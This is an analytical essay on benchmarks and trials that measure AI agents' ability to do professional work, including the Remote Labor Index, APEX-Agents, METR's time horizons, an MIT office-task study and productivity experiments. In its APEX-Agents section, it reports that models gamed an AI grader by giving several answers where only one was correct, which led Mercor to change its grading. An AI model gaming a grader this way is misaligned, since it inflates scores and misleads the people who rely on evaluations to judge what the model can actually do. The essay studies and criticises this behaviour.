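The setup had also changed. The first agents had an hour and at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July, reports that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each got up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% in a different harness, and Scale Labs lists no score for it in the new one. Some of the doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 may therefore be due to the harness, but nobody can say how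 much without running Opus 4.6 in the new harness. The gap between Manus and Opus 4.6 is only four projects, which could easily be luck.

Progress after June was even less regular. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5 and passed five more projects. At most ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 passed 56 more than Fable 5.1. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which reports the November ranking, says the Center for AI Safety describes the score as doubling every three months. That is about right as an average, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or about four doublings, in about 13 months. But most of the last doubling came from a single model, and two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

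Record scores also leave out newer models that scored lower than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro passed three projects, one fewer than GPT-5, which was released several months earlier.

A pass-or-fail measure can miss improvement too. At launch, Scale Labs also published Elo ratings for the agents, and newer models generally ranked above older ones even though all of them failed nearly every project. In July, the Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring much better than earlier attempts, but still unprofessional because of its crude prongs. None of the three Fable 5 projects it displayed would have passed as finished work. If many projects are nearly good enough, a modest improvement in the next model could make a lot of them pass at once. That might partly explain Fable 5.2's result, though the automation rate alone can't show it.

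### APEX-Agents

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes a test that puts the agent in a simulated office. Bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days building each of 33 "worlds", which contains the files and applications of an invented project. They then wrote 480 tasks for these worlds. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, using a file system that also holds documents about an unrelated client. The agent has no access to the web.

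About 90% of the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026) call for a written answer rather than a file. Under Pass@1, an agent succeeds only if it meets every rubric item in a single attempt. The paper reported a best score of 24.0% in January 2026, for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February, Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% in September, and Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2% by late November.

Those four numbers can't be read as a single trend because Mercor changed the test in September. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that in July they found models raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The AI grader checked only whether the right answer was present, so models could get credit without choosing between answers. In professional work, a banker preparing a valuation usually has to choose between the mean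 and the median and can't submit both.

Mercor cut the test to 80 tasks per profession, added missing information to the files, told the models not to hedge, and trained its grader to give hedged answers no credit. Some older models' scores fell by more than 20% under the new grading rule, but clearer tasks more than offset this overall. The rise from 30% to 68.6% therefore reflects both better models and an easier, fairer test.

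Scores from the revised version of APEX-Agents are comparable with each other. Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 80.1%, a gain of 0.61 in log-odds. The gain between the same two models was 1.17 on the Remote Labor Index, nearly twice as much. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents, slightly above Fable 5.2, but only 17.1% on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests would reach different conclusions about how fast agents are improving and which one to choose, depending on the test.

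A model with a high Pass@1 score can still be inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Bennett and colleagues ran each task four times. The most consistent model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. On some tasks, a model searched the office messages for the client's preferences in one run but not in another.

The change of grader matters because AI judges are the obvious substitute for human experts, who are slow and expensive to hire. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models, whose work human evaluators had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. For instance, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The judge would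 have had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice the flaw.

The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. But its errors were larger for the newer ones, so its scores would have made progress look faster than it was. Text answers with a clear rubric are much easier to check than 3D models, and Bennett and colleagues found their new grader more accurate on average than individual human graders. Even so, it seems wise to ask whether people have checked the grader on the latest AI models when looking at any AI-graded trend.

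### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

In autumn 2025, the best model on GDPval nearly matched professionals, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of projects. GPT-5 alone also shows this gap, winning 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but passing four of the Remote Labor Index's 240 freelance projects.

Length on its own probably doesn't explain much of the low scores on freelance projects. In July the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones. A freelance project did take 29 hours on average, compared with seven for a GDPval task, and Brand and Burnham gave this as one reason for the low scores.

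A poor setup could also have held the agents back. An hour is very little time to make an animated film, and programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop the testers used. However, Claude Opus 4.5 had a better selection of software and far more time, and still passed only nine projects.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points to a difference in instructions, with GDPval describing its tasks in detail and the freelance briefs being underspecified. Brand and Burnham partly disagree. They found that both tests supply all the necessary information. Both views could be right, because a brief can contain every measurement and still leave the designer to decide what looks good. Patwardhan and colleagues have some evidence that instructions matter. GPT-5 did worse when they cut their prompts to an average of 42% of the original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to lay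 out the result.

The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which language models are good at, while most of the freelance projects call for visual or audio work. The few successes at launch fit this explanation fairly well. According to Scale Labs, they were concentrated in report writing, data retrieval, audio and simple images such as logos. The failures included buildings whose design changed from one view to the next, videos that stopped early, and files that wouldn't open.

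Scores also vary widely on written work, so the medium can't be the whole explanation. In Mercor's November results, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.9% on the public GDPval tasks and 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks built by attorneys and graded on finished products such as memos and marked-up contracts. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GDPval and the freelance projects. Much of it must come from how hard the tasks are and how strictly they are graded, so none of these percentages measures the share of professional work that agents can do.

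### What a high score would mean for a job

Brand and Burnham expected progress on all three tests to go along with real usefulness. They argued that the tests cover a wide range of tasks that take people hours or days, so a model that improves on them is likely to help with similar work. But they didn't think even very high scores would show that an agent could take over a job.

Brand and Burnham's main reason is that the tasks are self-contained, meaning the agent works from one fixed request and hands in one result. An employee would ask what the client meant, show someone a draft, and know the company's policies and what went wrong last time. APEX-Agents comes somewhat closer to real work by hiding the relevant files among irrelevant ones, but its clutter is artificial. Brand and Burnham therefore expected high-scoring agents to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with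 people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

One could object that this sets the bar too high, because a lot of freelance work consists of receiving a brief and delivering a file. The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring that work directly, and Brand and Burnham accept that its clean setup is more realistic for freelancers than for office staff. The objection has become stronger since February, when the best score was 4%. Still, the index leaves out any project that involved working directly with the client, and it doesn't test whether an agent could find clients.

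Epoch AI has since tried a test with less of the work done in advance, so the models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave them tasks that the institute's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards staff would apply to a colleague. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. A plan that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still need a person to redo it, so this score doesn't mean the models finished 65% of the tasks. A follow-up that included two newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

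## Does progress reach all tasks gradually, or one length of task at a time?

A manager deciding what work to give an agent needs to know how progress is spread across tasks, not just the agent's average score. If agents fail nearly all long tasks until a new model suddenly completes them, some kinds of work could go from impossible for agents to routine within a year. If each new model gets a bit better at tasks of every length, the manager has more warning, but can't assume any task will stay too hard for agents.

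Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call the sudden pattern a crashing wave and the gradual one a rising tide. Their group, MIT FutureTech, asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to written tasks, and the ratings look like a rising tide. METR's results, mostly from software tasks, look more like a crashing wave. Both groups plotted success against the time a person would need for the task, so they disagree mainly about how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

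### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing share-trading strategies by a factor of about 30. A program scores every attempt, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail.

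To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid skilled professionals to do them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks its researchers estimated the time instead. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. Success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

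A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

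The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors and agents on some of METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. So a "two-hour" task might take an experienced maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

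The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a suite of 228 tasks. The table compares the doubling times from the old and new suites.

| Models released | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
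|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show faster growth in recent years, but that growth looks even faster on the new suite. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also tested fewer models on the new suite and reused the old estimates for models from before 2023, so the first row could not have changed much.

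The growth rate seems fairly robust to errors in the human timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) re-analysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic timing error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time might change as well.

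### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. When an agent can do most of these tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR's fitted curves of success against task length were slightly too shallow until March 2026, when METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. Most of the data for a strong agent come from tasks it can already do, and a shallower curve through those data crosses 50% success at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported that the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

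Easy tasks can distort the result in the same way. As an experiment, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The occasional failures had been flattening the curve and pushing the 50% point towards longer tasks.

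A handful of tasks can matter just as much. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Timing errors probably inflate the figure too, because METR is likely to have overestimated the length of some of the tasks with the longest recorded times. METR's rough correction for this would cut the model's horizon by 25–40%.

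In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. METR raised that limit in November with a new round of tests, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the originals, and that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

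### How small errors become a crashing wave

The usual explanation for a steep curve is that long tasks have many steps and one bad step can ruin the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can't repair them. It then completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is 82%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step | Gain in percentage points |
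|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 46 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 36 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The improvement per step is the same in every row, but people who do 20-step tasks would see a large change and people who do 500-step tasks would see almost none. If the next model got 99.9% of its steps right, its success rate on 500-step tasks would jump to 61%, which is the kind of sudden gain that "crashing wave" describes.

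METR's results fit this explanation only roughly. If errors were independent and any one of them ruined the task, the 50% horizon would always be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, and for Opus 4.6 it was about ten times as long. Success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than this explanation predicts.

One likely reason is that agents can repair some mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and found that 12 of them failed because the agent kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. Only 2 of 32 failures by the later model o1 were of that kind. Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed, and mixing them produces a more gradual curve than any single kind of task would.

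### The rising tide in office work

The MIT group started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a text-only model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then turned each task into specific cases of about 150 words that included all the necessary information.

Mertens and colleagues collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each answer was a single response of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers, without being told that AI had written them. By July 2026, the group had 60,845 usable ratings, covering 12,078 cases of 6,648 tasks.

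The raters used a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would view the answer. A score of 1 means starting from scratch, and scores from 4 to 6 mean the answer is useful after editing. An answer that scores 7 is just good enough to use without edits. An 8 matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

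Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of scoring at least 7 by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 34%. The difference may be larger for a single model, since METR's gap between 50% and 80% horizons implies a drop of about 2 per tenfold increase.

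The best models' success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across the whole range of task lengths, from tasks that take people five minutes to those that take 24 hours. On tasks of about an hour and a half, for example, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Larger models had a smaller advantage on long tasks than on short ones, while newer models had about the same advantage on both. Mertens and colleagues' fitted curves put models with over 100 billion parameters about 10 percentage points ahead of smaller ones on ten-minute tasks, but less than 6 points ahead on 40-hour tasks. Models from 2025 led those from 2023 and 2024 by about 8 points on the short tasks and 9 on the long ones. The size comparison is somewhat uncertain because some companies don't publish how large their models are, so the group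 had to classify those models without knowing their size.

### How a ten-point gain becomes a 43-fold increase in length

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is close to METR's 89 days. This doubling time describes the same data as the gain of 10 percentage points in 15 months, although it sounds far more dramatic.

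In log-odds, a 60% success rate is 0.41 and a 70% rate is 0.85, a difference of 0.44. On the MIT curve, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. A gain of 0.44 therefore offsets 0.44/0.27, or about 1.64, tenfold increases in length, and 10^1.64 is about 43. A newer model that succeeds on 70% of tasks lasting an hour and a half would succeed on 60% of tasks 43 times as long, or about 65 hours. That is about 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months.

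The table repeats this calculation for steeper curves. In each case, success on a task of fixed length rises from 60% to 70% in 15 months.

| Fall in log-odds when tasks get ten times longer | Equivalent increase in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (MIT's estimate for its own tasks) | 43 times | 2.8 months |
| 1.08 (MIT's estimate for METR's tasks) | 2.6 times | 11 months |
| 2 (implied by METR's 50% and 80% horizons) | 1.7 times | 20 months |

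Two studies can report the same doubling time and describe very different rates of improvement. METR's doubling time of 89 days corresponds to a gain of roughly 1.3 to 2.5 in log-odds a year, depending on which of its two slopes one uses. Mertens and colleagues found a gain of 0.41 a year. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task today, that chance would rise to 60% in a year at the rate Mertens and colleagues found, and to between 79% and 92% at METR's.

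Mertens and colleagues say that they prefer to measure progress by the success rate for this reason. On a nearly flat curve, even a negligible improvement would produce a spectacular doubling time. Their own results contain an example. For answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time is only 1.6 months, which they describe as faster progress. Yet the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve at that standard, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for answers that are just good enough. (The halving time isn't a pure measure of speed either, because failures take longer to halve where success rates are low.)

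The same problem may affect part of METR's trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's new suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in 2025. Some of that rapid growth may have come from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

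### Why is the MIT curve so flat?

Mertens and colleagues extend the step-by-step model to explain the difference. They assume that the number of critical steps in a task, those that could ruin it, is proportional to T^γ, where T is the task's length. If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps, and if γ is smaller, the increase is less than tenfold. The slope of the curve is then −γ/s, where s is how much the number of steps a model can get through varies from case to case.

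If γ is 1 for METR's tasks and s is the same in both studies, γ would be 0.25 for MIT's tasks, because the MIT slope is a quarter of METR's. An MIT task ten times as long would then have only 1.8 times as many critical steps. That is plausible for much office work, since a person might spend most of a long task reading, typing or formatting, and a weak paragraph in a training plan doesn't necessarily spoil the next one. But we can infer only the ratio of γ to s from the curve, so it could also be flat because the tasks vary widely in ways that have little to do with their length.

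Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference in slope. In the MIT study, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only −0.29, much shallower than the slope for METR's software tasks. In half of the study's 22 occupational groups, including law and most healthcare work, the data showed no clear relationship between task length and success.

Errors in the raters' estimates of task length would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. METR's researchers were within a factor of four about 80% of the time when they estimated task lengths without timing anyone. A typical error as large as 5.5 therefore seems unlikely, though smaller errors could explain part of the difference.

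A more serious concern is whether the long tasks in the MIT study were long for the models. One task, which a rater estimated would take a week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing firm with 1,200 employees. A training specialist might spend that week interviewing managers, checking budgets and revising drafts. The model received the budget and constraints in a paragraph, and had to describe a programme in at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, hurt models on long tasks, and 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the limit also means that the task did not require the full product of a week's work.

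The models also failed fairly often on short tasks, which flattens the curve by lowering its short-task end. In one five-minute task, the model had to write three restaurant bills by hand because the till had broken down. One answer charged two groups $6 each for half of a $6 dish. Mertens and colleagues estimate that even the best models in the study never reached an 80% success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes.

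Raters' mistakes could have a similar effect. They had to guess what a manager would accept, and nobody used the answers to do a job. If the true success rate fell from 90% on short tasks to 30% on long ones, but raters misjudged a quarter of the answers at random, the measured rate would fall only from 70% to 40%, and the slope in log-odds would shrink by more than half. Mertens and colleagues used attention checks, and excluded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. These precautions would filter out careless raters, but not conscientious ones who missed an error.

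The Remote Labor Index offers some support for a flat curve, since agents did no worse on its longer projects. But they were still failing most projects at that point, so any effect of length would be hard to see.

METR's tasks have the opposite weakness, because a program must be able to check the result. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for features that make them "messy", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance on the messier half had improved at a similar pace. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' horizons on real research inside OpenAI are much shorter than METR's chart suggests.

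For its November update, METR tested models on some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is easy to place on a chart of task length, since a person could spend an hour or a month designing a test, and the extra time wouldn't necessarily make it useful.

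### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, the best models will complete most of the study's tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. The range is 85–96% for work of an average worker's quality and 78–91% for better work.

The calculation extends a straight line in log-odds. For the longest tasks in the data, which take about five days, the fitted success rate in mid-2024 was 44%, or −0.24 in log-odds. Adding 0.41 a year for five and a half years gives about 2.0, or 88%. The projection assumes that models keep improving at the 2024–2025 rate and that the slope stays the same. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with a different kind of curve. They call the projection an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate and improvements in algorithms may be slowing.

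The projection is an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up. The newest models in the study date from August 2025 and the trend covers only 15 months, so the ratings can't show whether later models have followed the trend. The projection also covers only tasks that GPT-4 had judged suitable for AI, where the model was given all the information and wrote a single answer.

Even if the projection is right and agents improve gradually on single tasks, employers who give them whole projects may see sudden improvement. Suppose an agent must complete ten such tasks without help to finish a project. If its failures are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent with a 70% success rate on each task would finish about 3% of projects. At 88% it would finish 28%, and at 97% it would finish 74%.

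## Do professionals work faster and better when given a stronger model?

Most trials of AI at work compare people given an AI tool with people given none. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports one with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. They worked faster with AI on all three tasks, but the quality of their work rose on two and fell on the third, acquiring knowledge. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Market Business News) describes a trial that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran with 133 patent lawyers. An AI assistant raised the quality of the lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary). Trials like these can show whether AI helps, but not whether a newer model helps more, because they don't compare models.

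To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different models. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has done this twice, and METR has run a pilot.

### Translators

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance platforms Freelancer and Fiverr to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each person translated the first text without AI, to measure their ability, and then five more, either unaided or with one of 13 models. Three experienced translators graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $10 for completing all six texts, plus $2 for each one graded at least 6.

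A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per text by 12.3%, or about 50 seconds, and raised grades by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations). The p-values were 0.001 or lower, so effects this large would be very rare if the choice of model made no difference. Merali calls these relationships "scaling laws", after the formulas that predict a model's loss.

Translators who used a model were 31% faster than those who didn't, but their grades were only 0.2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Grades rose by 0.25 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so the weakest models probably didn't improve the translations at all.

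Merali also split the translators by how quickly they had finished the first text. Using a model with ten times the compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time (about 90 seconds) and the faster half 4.9% (about 21 seconds). The smaller saving isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Merali calls the slower half low-skilled and the faster half high-skilled, but the slower translators may just have been more careful.

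Translation is a favourable case for AI because the model's first draft can be close to the finished product. A consultant or manager usually has to do more with the model's answer.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more varied work with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly recruited through the research platform Prolific. Some had no AI, and the others had one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, an analyst had to recommend which of four checkout pages an online grocer should use. In another, a manager had to write to a client who had cancelled a contract and plan how to prevent the same failures. Experts graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if the grade was at least 5.

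Task time fell by about 8% for each year of progress in the models (p ≈ 0.04). At that rate, a task that takes 25 minutes now would take 23 minutes in a year and about 19.5 in three years. After three years, someone who does ten such tasks a day would save nearly an hour a day.

However, the 8% also reflects a comparison between people with and without AI. Merali included the people without AI, who made up about a third of the sample, and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If people with AI are faster, this produces a downward trend in task time even if all 13 models are equally good. If the models' release dates were spread evenly from mid-2023 to August 2025, a constant 18% gap between the two groups would produce the whole 8% trend. The gap in average time was 6–9%, depending on the adjustments, which would account for perhaps a third to a half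 of the trend.

Among people who had a model, Merali found that task time fell by about 6% with ten times the training compute (p = 0.31). The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% faster to 6% slower, so this part of the trial doesn't establish that stronger models made people faster. When Merali registered the trial of white-collar work in May 2025, this comparison of productivity against training compute was the main planned analysis.

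Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, so a 6% saving per tenfold increase comes to 4.8% a year. Merali subtracts this from the total of 8.3% and credits the remaining 3.5% to algorithms. But the compute estimate is so uncertain that compute could account for more than the whole gain or for none of it. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a comparison by compute alone credits compute with some of the gain from algorithms.

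The gains from AI were much smaller on tasks that required tools, such as making a schedule in a spreadsheet or extracting figures from long PDFs. Having any model raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tool tasks. Merali reports that each year of model progress cut the time for analysis and writing by 10.7% and the time for tool tasks by 4.8%. That gap nearly disappeared after adjustment for the participants' backgrounds and abilities, with yearly falls of 10.5% and 9.6%.

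These results don't measure how well agents use tools, because participants worked with the models through a chat window and the models couldn't open spreadsheets or send emails. Merali acknowledges that the trial may therefore underestimate what AI could do on these tasks.

Merali reports that AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, even though the average time fell by less than a tenth. The 81% is so high partly because it seems to be the gain divided by the predicted pay for a single reference task. The unadjusted averages were $0.98 a minute without AI and $1.47 with it, a rise of 50%. A few very fast workers can also raise the average considerably, because someone who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute, while someone who takes half an hour earns $0.50. Merali uses the 81% and the 8% trend to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, so the weaknesses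 of both figures also affect that estimate.

### Better models, but no better work

The second trial's most important result is about quality. For the tasks that didn't need tools, Merali also had experts grade the answers that models produced on their own. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Merali's regression tables.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 | Change in grade with ten times the compute |
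|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 | |
| People with a model | 4.3 | −0.03 (−0.33 to 0.27) |
| Models alone | About 3.3 to over 6, depending on the model | 0.51 (0.21 to 0.82) |

The models' own answers improved with more compute, but the work of people using the models still scored around 4.3. People improved the weaker models' answers, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 without human help. With the strongest models, people handed in worse work than the model produced alone. Merali concludes that people can only improve answers that are slightly better than their own, and that they bring much better answers down towards their own level.

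Another of Merali's regressions seems to contradict this, but almost all of the improvement it shows could come from the difference between having a model and not having one. Grades on the same tasks rise by 0.032 points for each month of model progress, or nearly 0.4 a year, and the result is highly significant. The regression again includes the people without AI, who account for 99 of the 266 observations, and counts them as month zero. Suppose everyone without AI scored 3.52 and everyone with AI scored 4.34, whichever model they had. With release dates spread evenly as before, the fitted line would still rise by about 0.03 points a month.

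The flat line is still only weak evidence that better models don't help people produce better work. It is based on 167 pieces of work, or about 13 per model, so each model's average could easily be off by almost a point. One unusually good group with a weak model and one bad group with a strong model could hide a real improvement. In the translation trial, grades rose by 0.25 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the second trial can't rule out a gain of that size.

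Chance is less likely to explain the whole difference between assisted work and the models' own answers, because the two slopes differ by 0.54 points, with a margin of error of about 0.43. But the highest grades for models alone may be somewhat inflated. Each of the 11 models Merali tested this way produced only about ten graded answers. The fitted line gives a grade of about 5.0 for a model with ten times the compute of the largest ones in the translation trial, so an average above 6 probably includes some luck.

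The bonus may have mattered too, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. This could explain why participants didn't polish good work, but it doesn't explain why the average stayed below 5. Someone with a strong model could have submitted its answer after a few minutes and had a good chance of doubling their pay. Perhaps participants couldn't tell how good the answer was, or felt that they were supposed to do the work themselves.

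Participants may also have got weaker answers from the model than Merali did. A model given the full brief can address every requirement, but a person using a chat window may paste in only part of it or ask about one point at a time. On average, participants rated their use of the model at 3.59 out of 5, so some presumably did much of the work without it. The trial wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

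A stronger model doesn't seem to have made people much faster, either. On the same tasks, people using a model with ten times the compute were about 5% faster, or 1% after adjustment for their backgrounds, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. If these estimates are roughly right, a company that gives its staff a stronger chatbot and changes nothing else may gain little. It might do better to let the model write the whole memo and teach staff to recognise when the memo needs no changes.

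### Developers who won't work without AI

METR's trials compare software developers' work with and without AI, and the results show how improving tools can make progress harder to measure. In the first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fortune reports that the developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

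That result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

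| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimated time needed with AI, relative to working without it, was almost a third lower for the returning developers than in the first trial, less than a year earlier. That is a far faster fall than Merali's 8%, but it is uncertain because the two intervals overlap and only ten people returned. The developers' tools had also changed along with the models, as many had started to use coding agents such as Claude Code.

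More developers also refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

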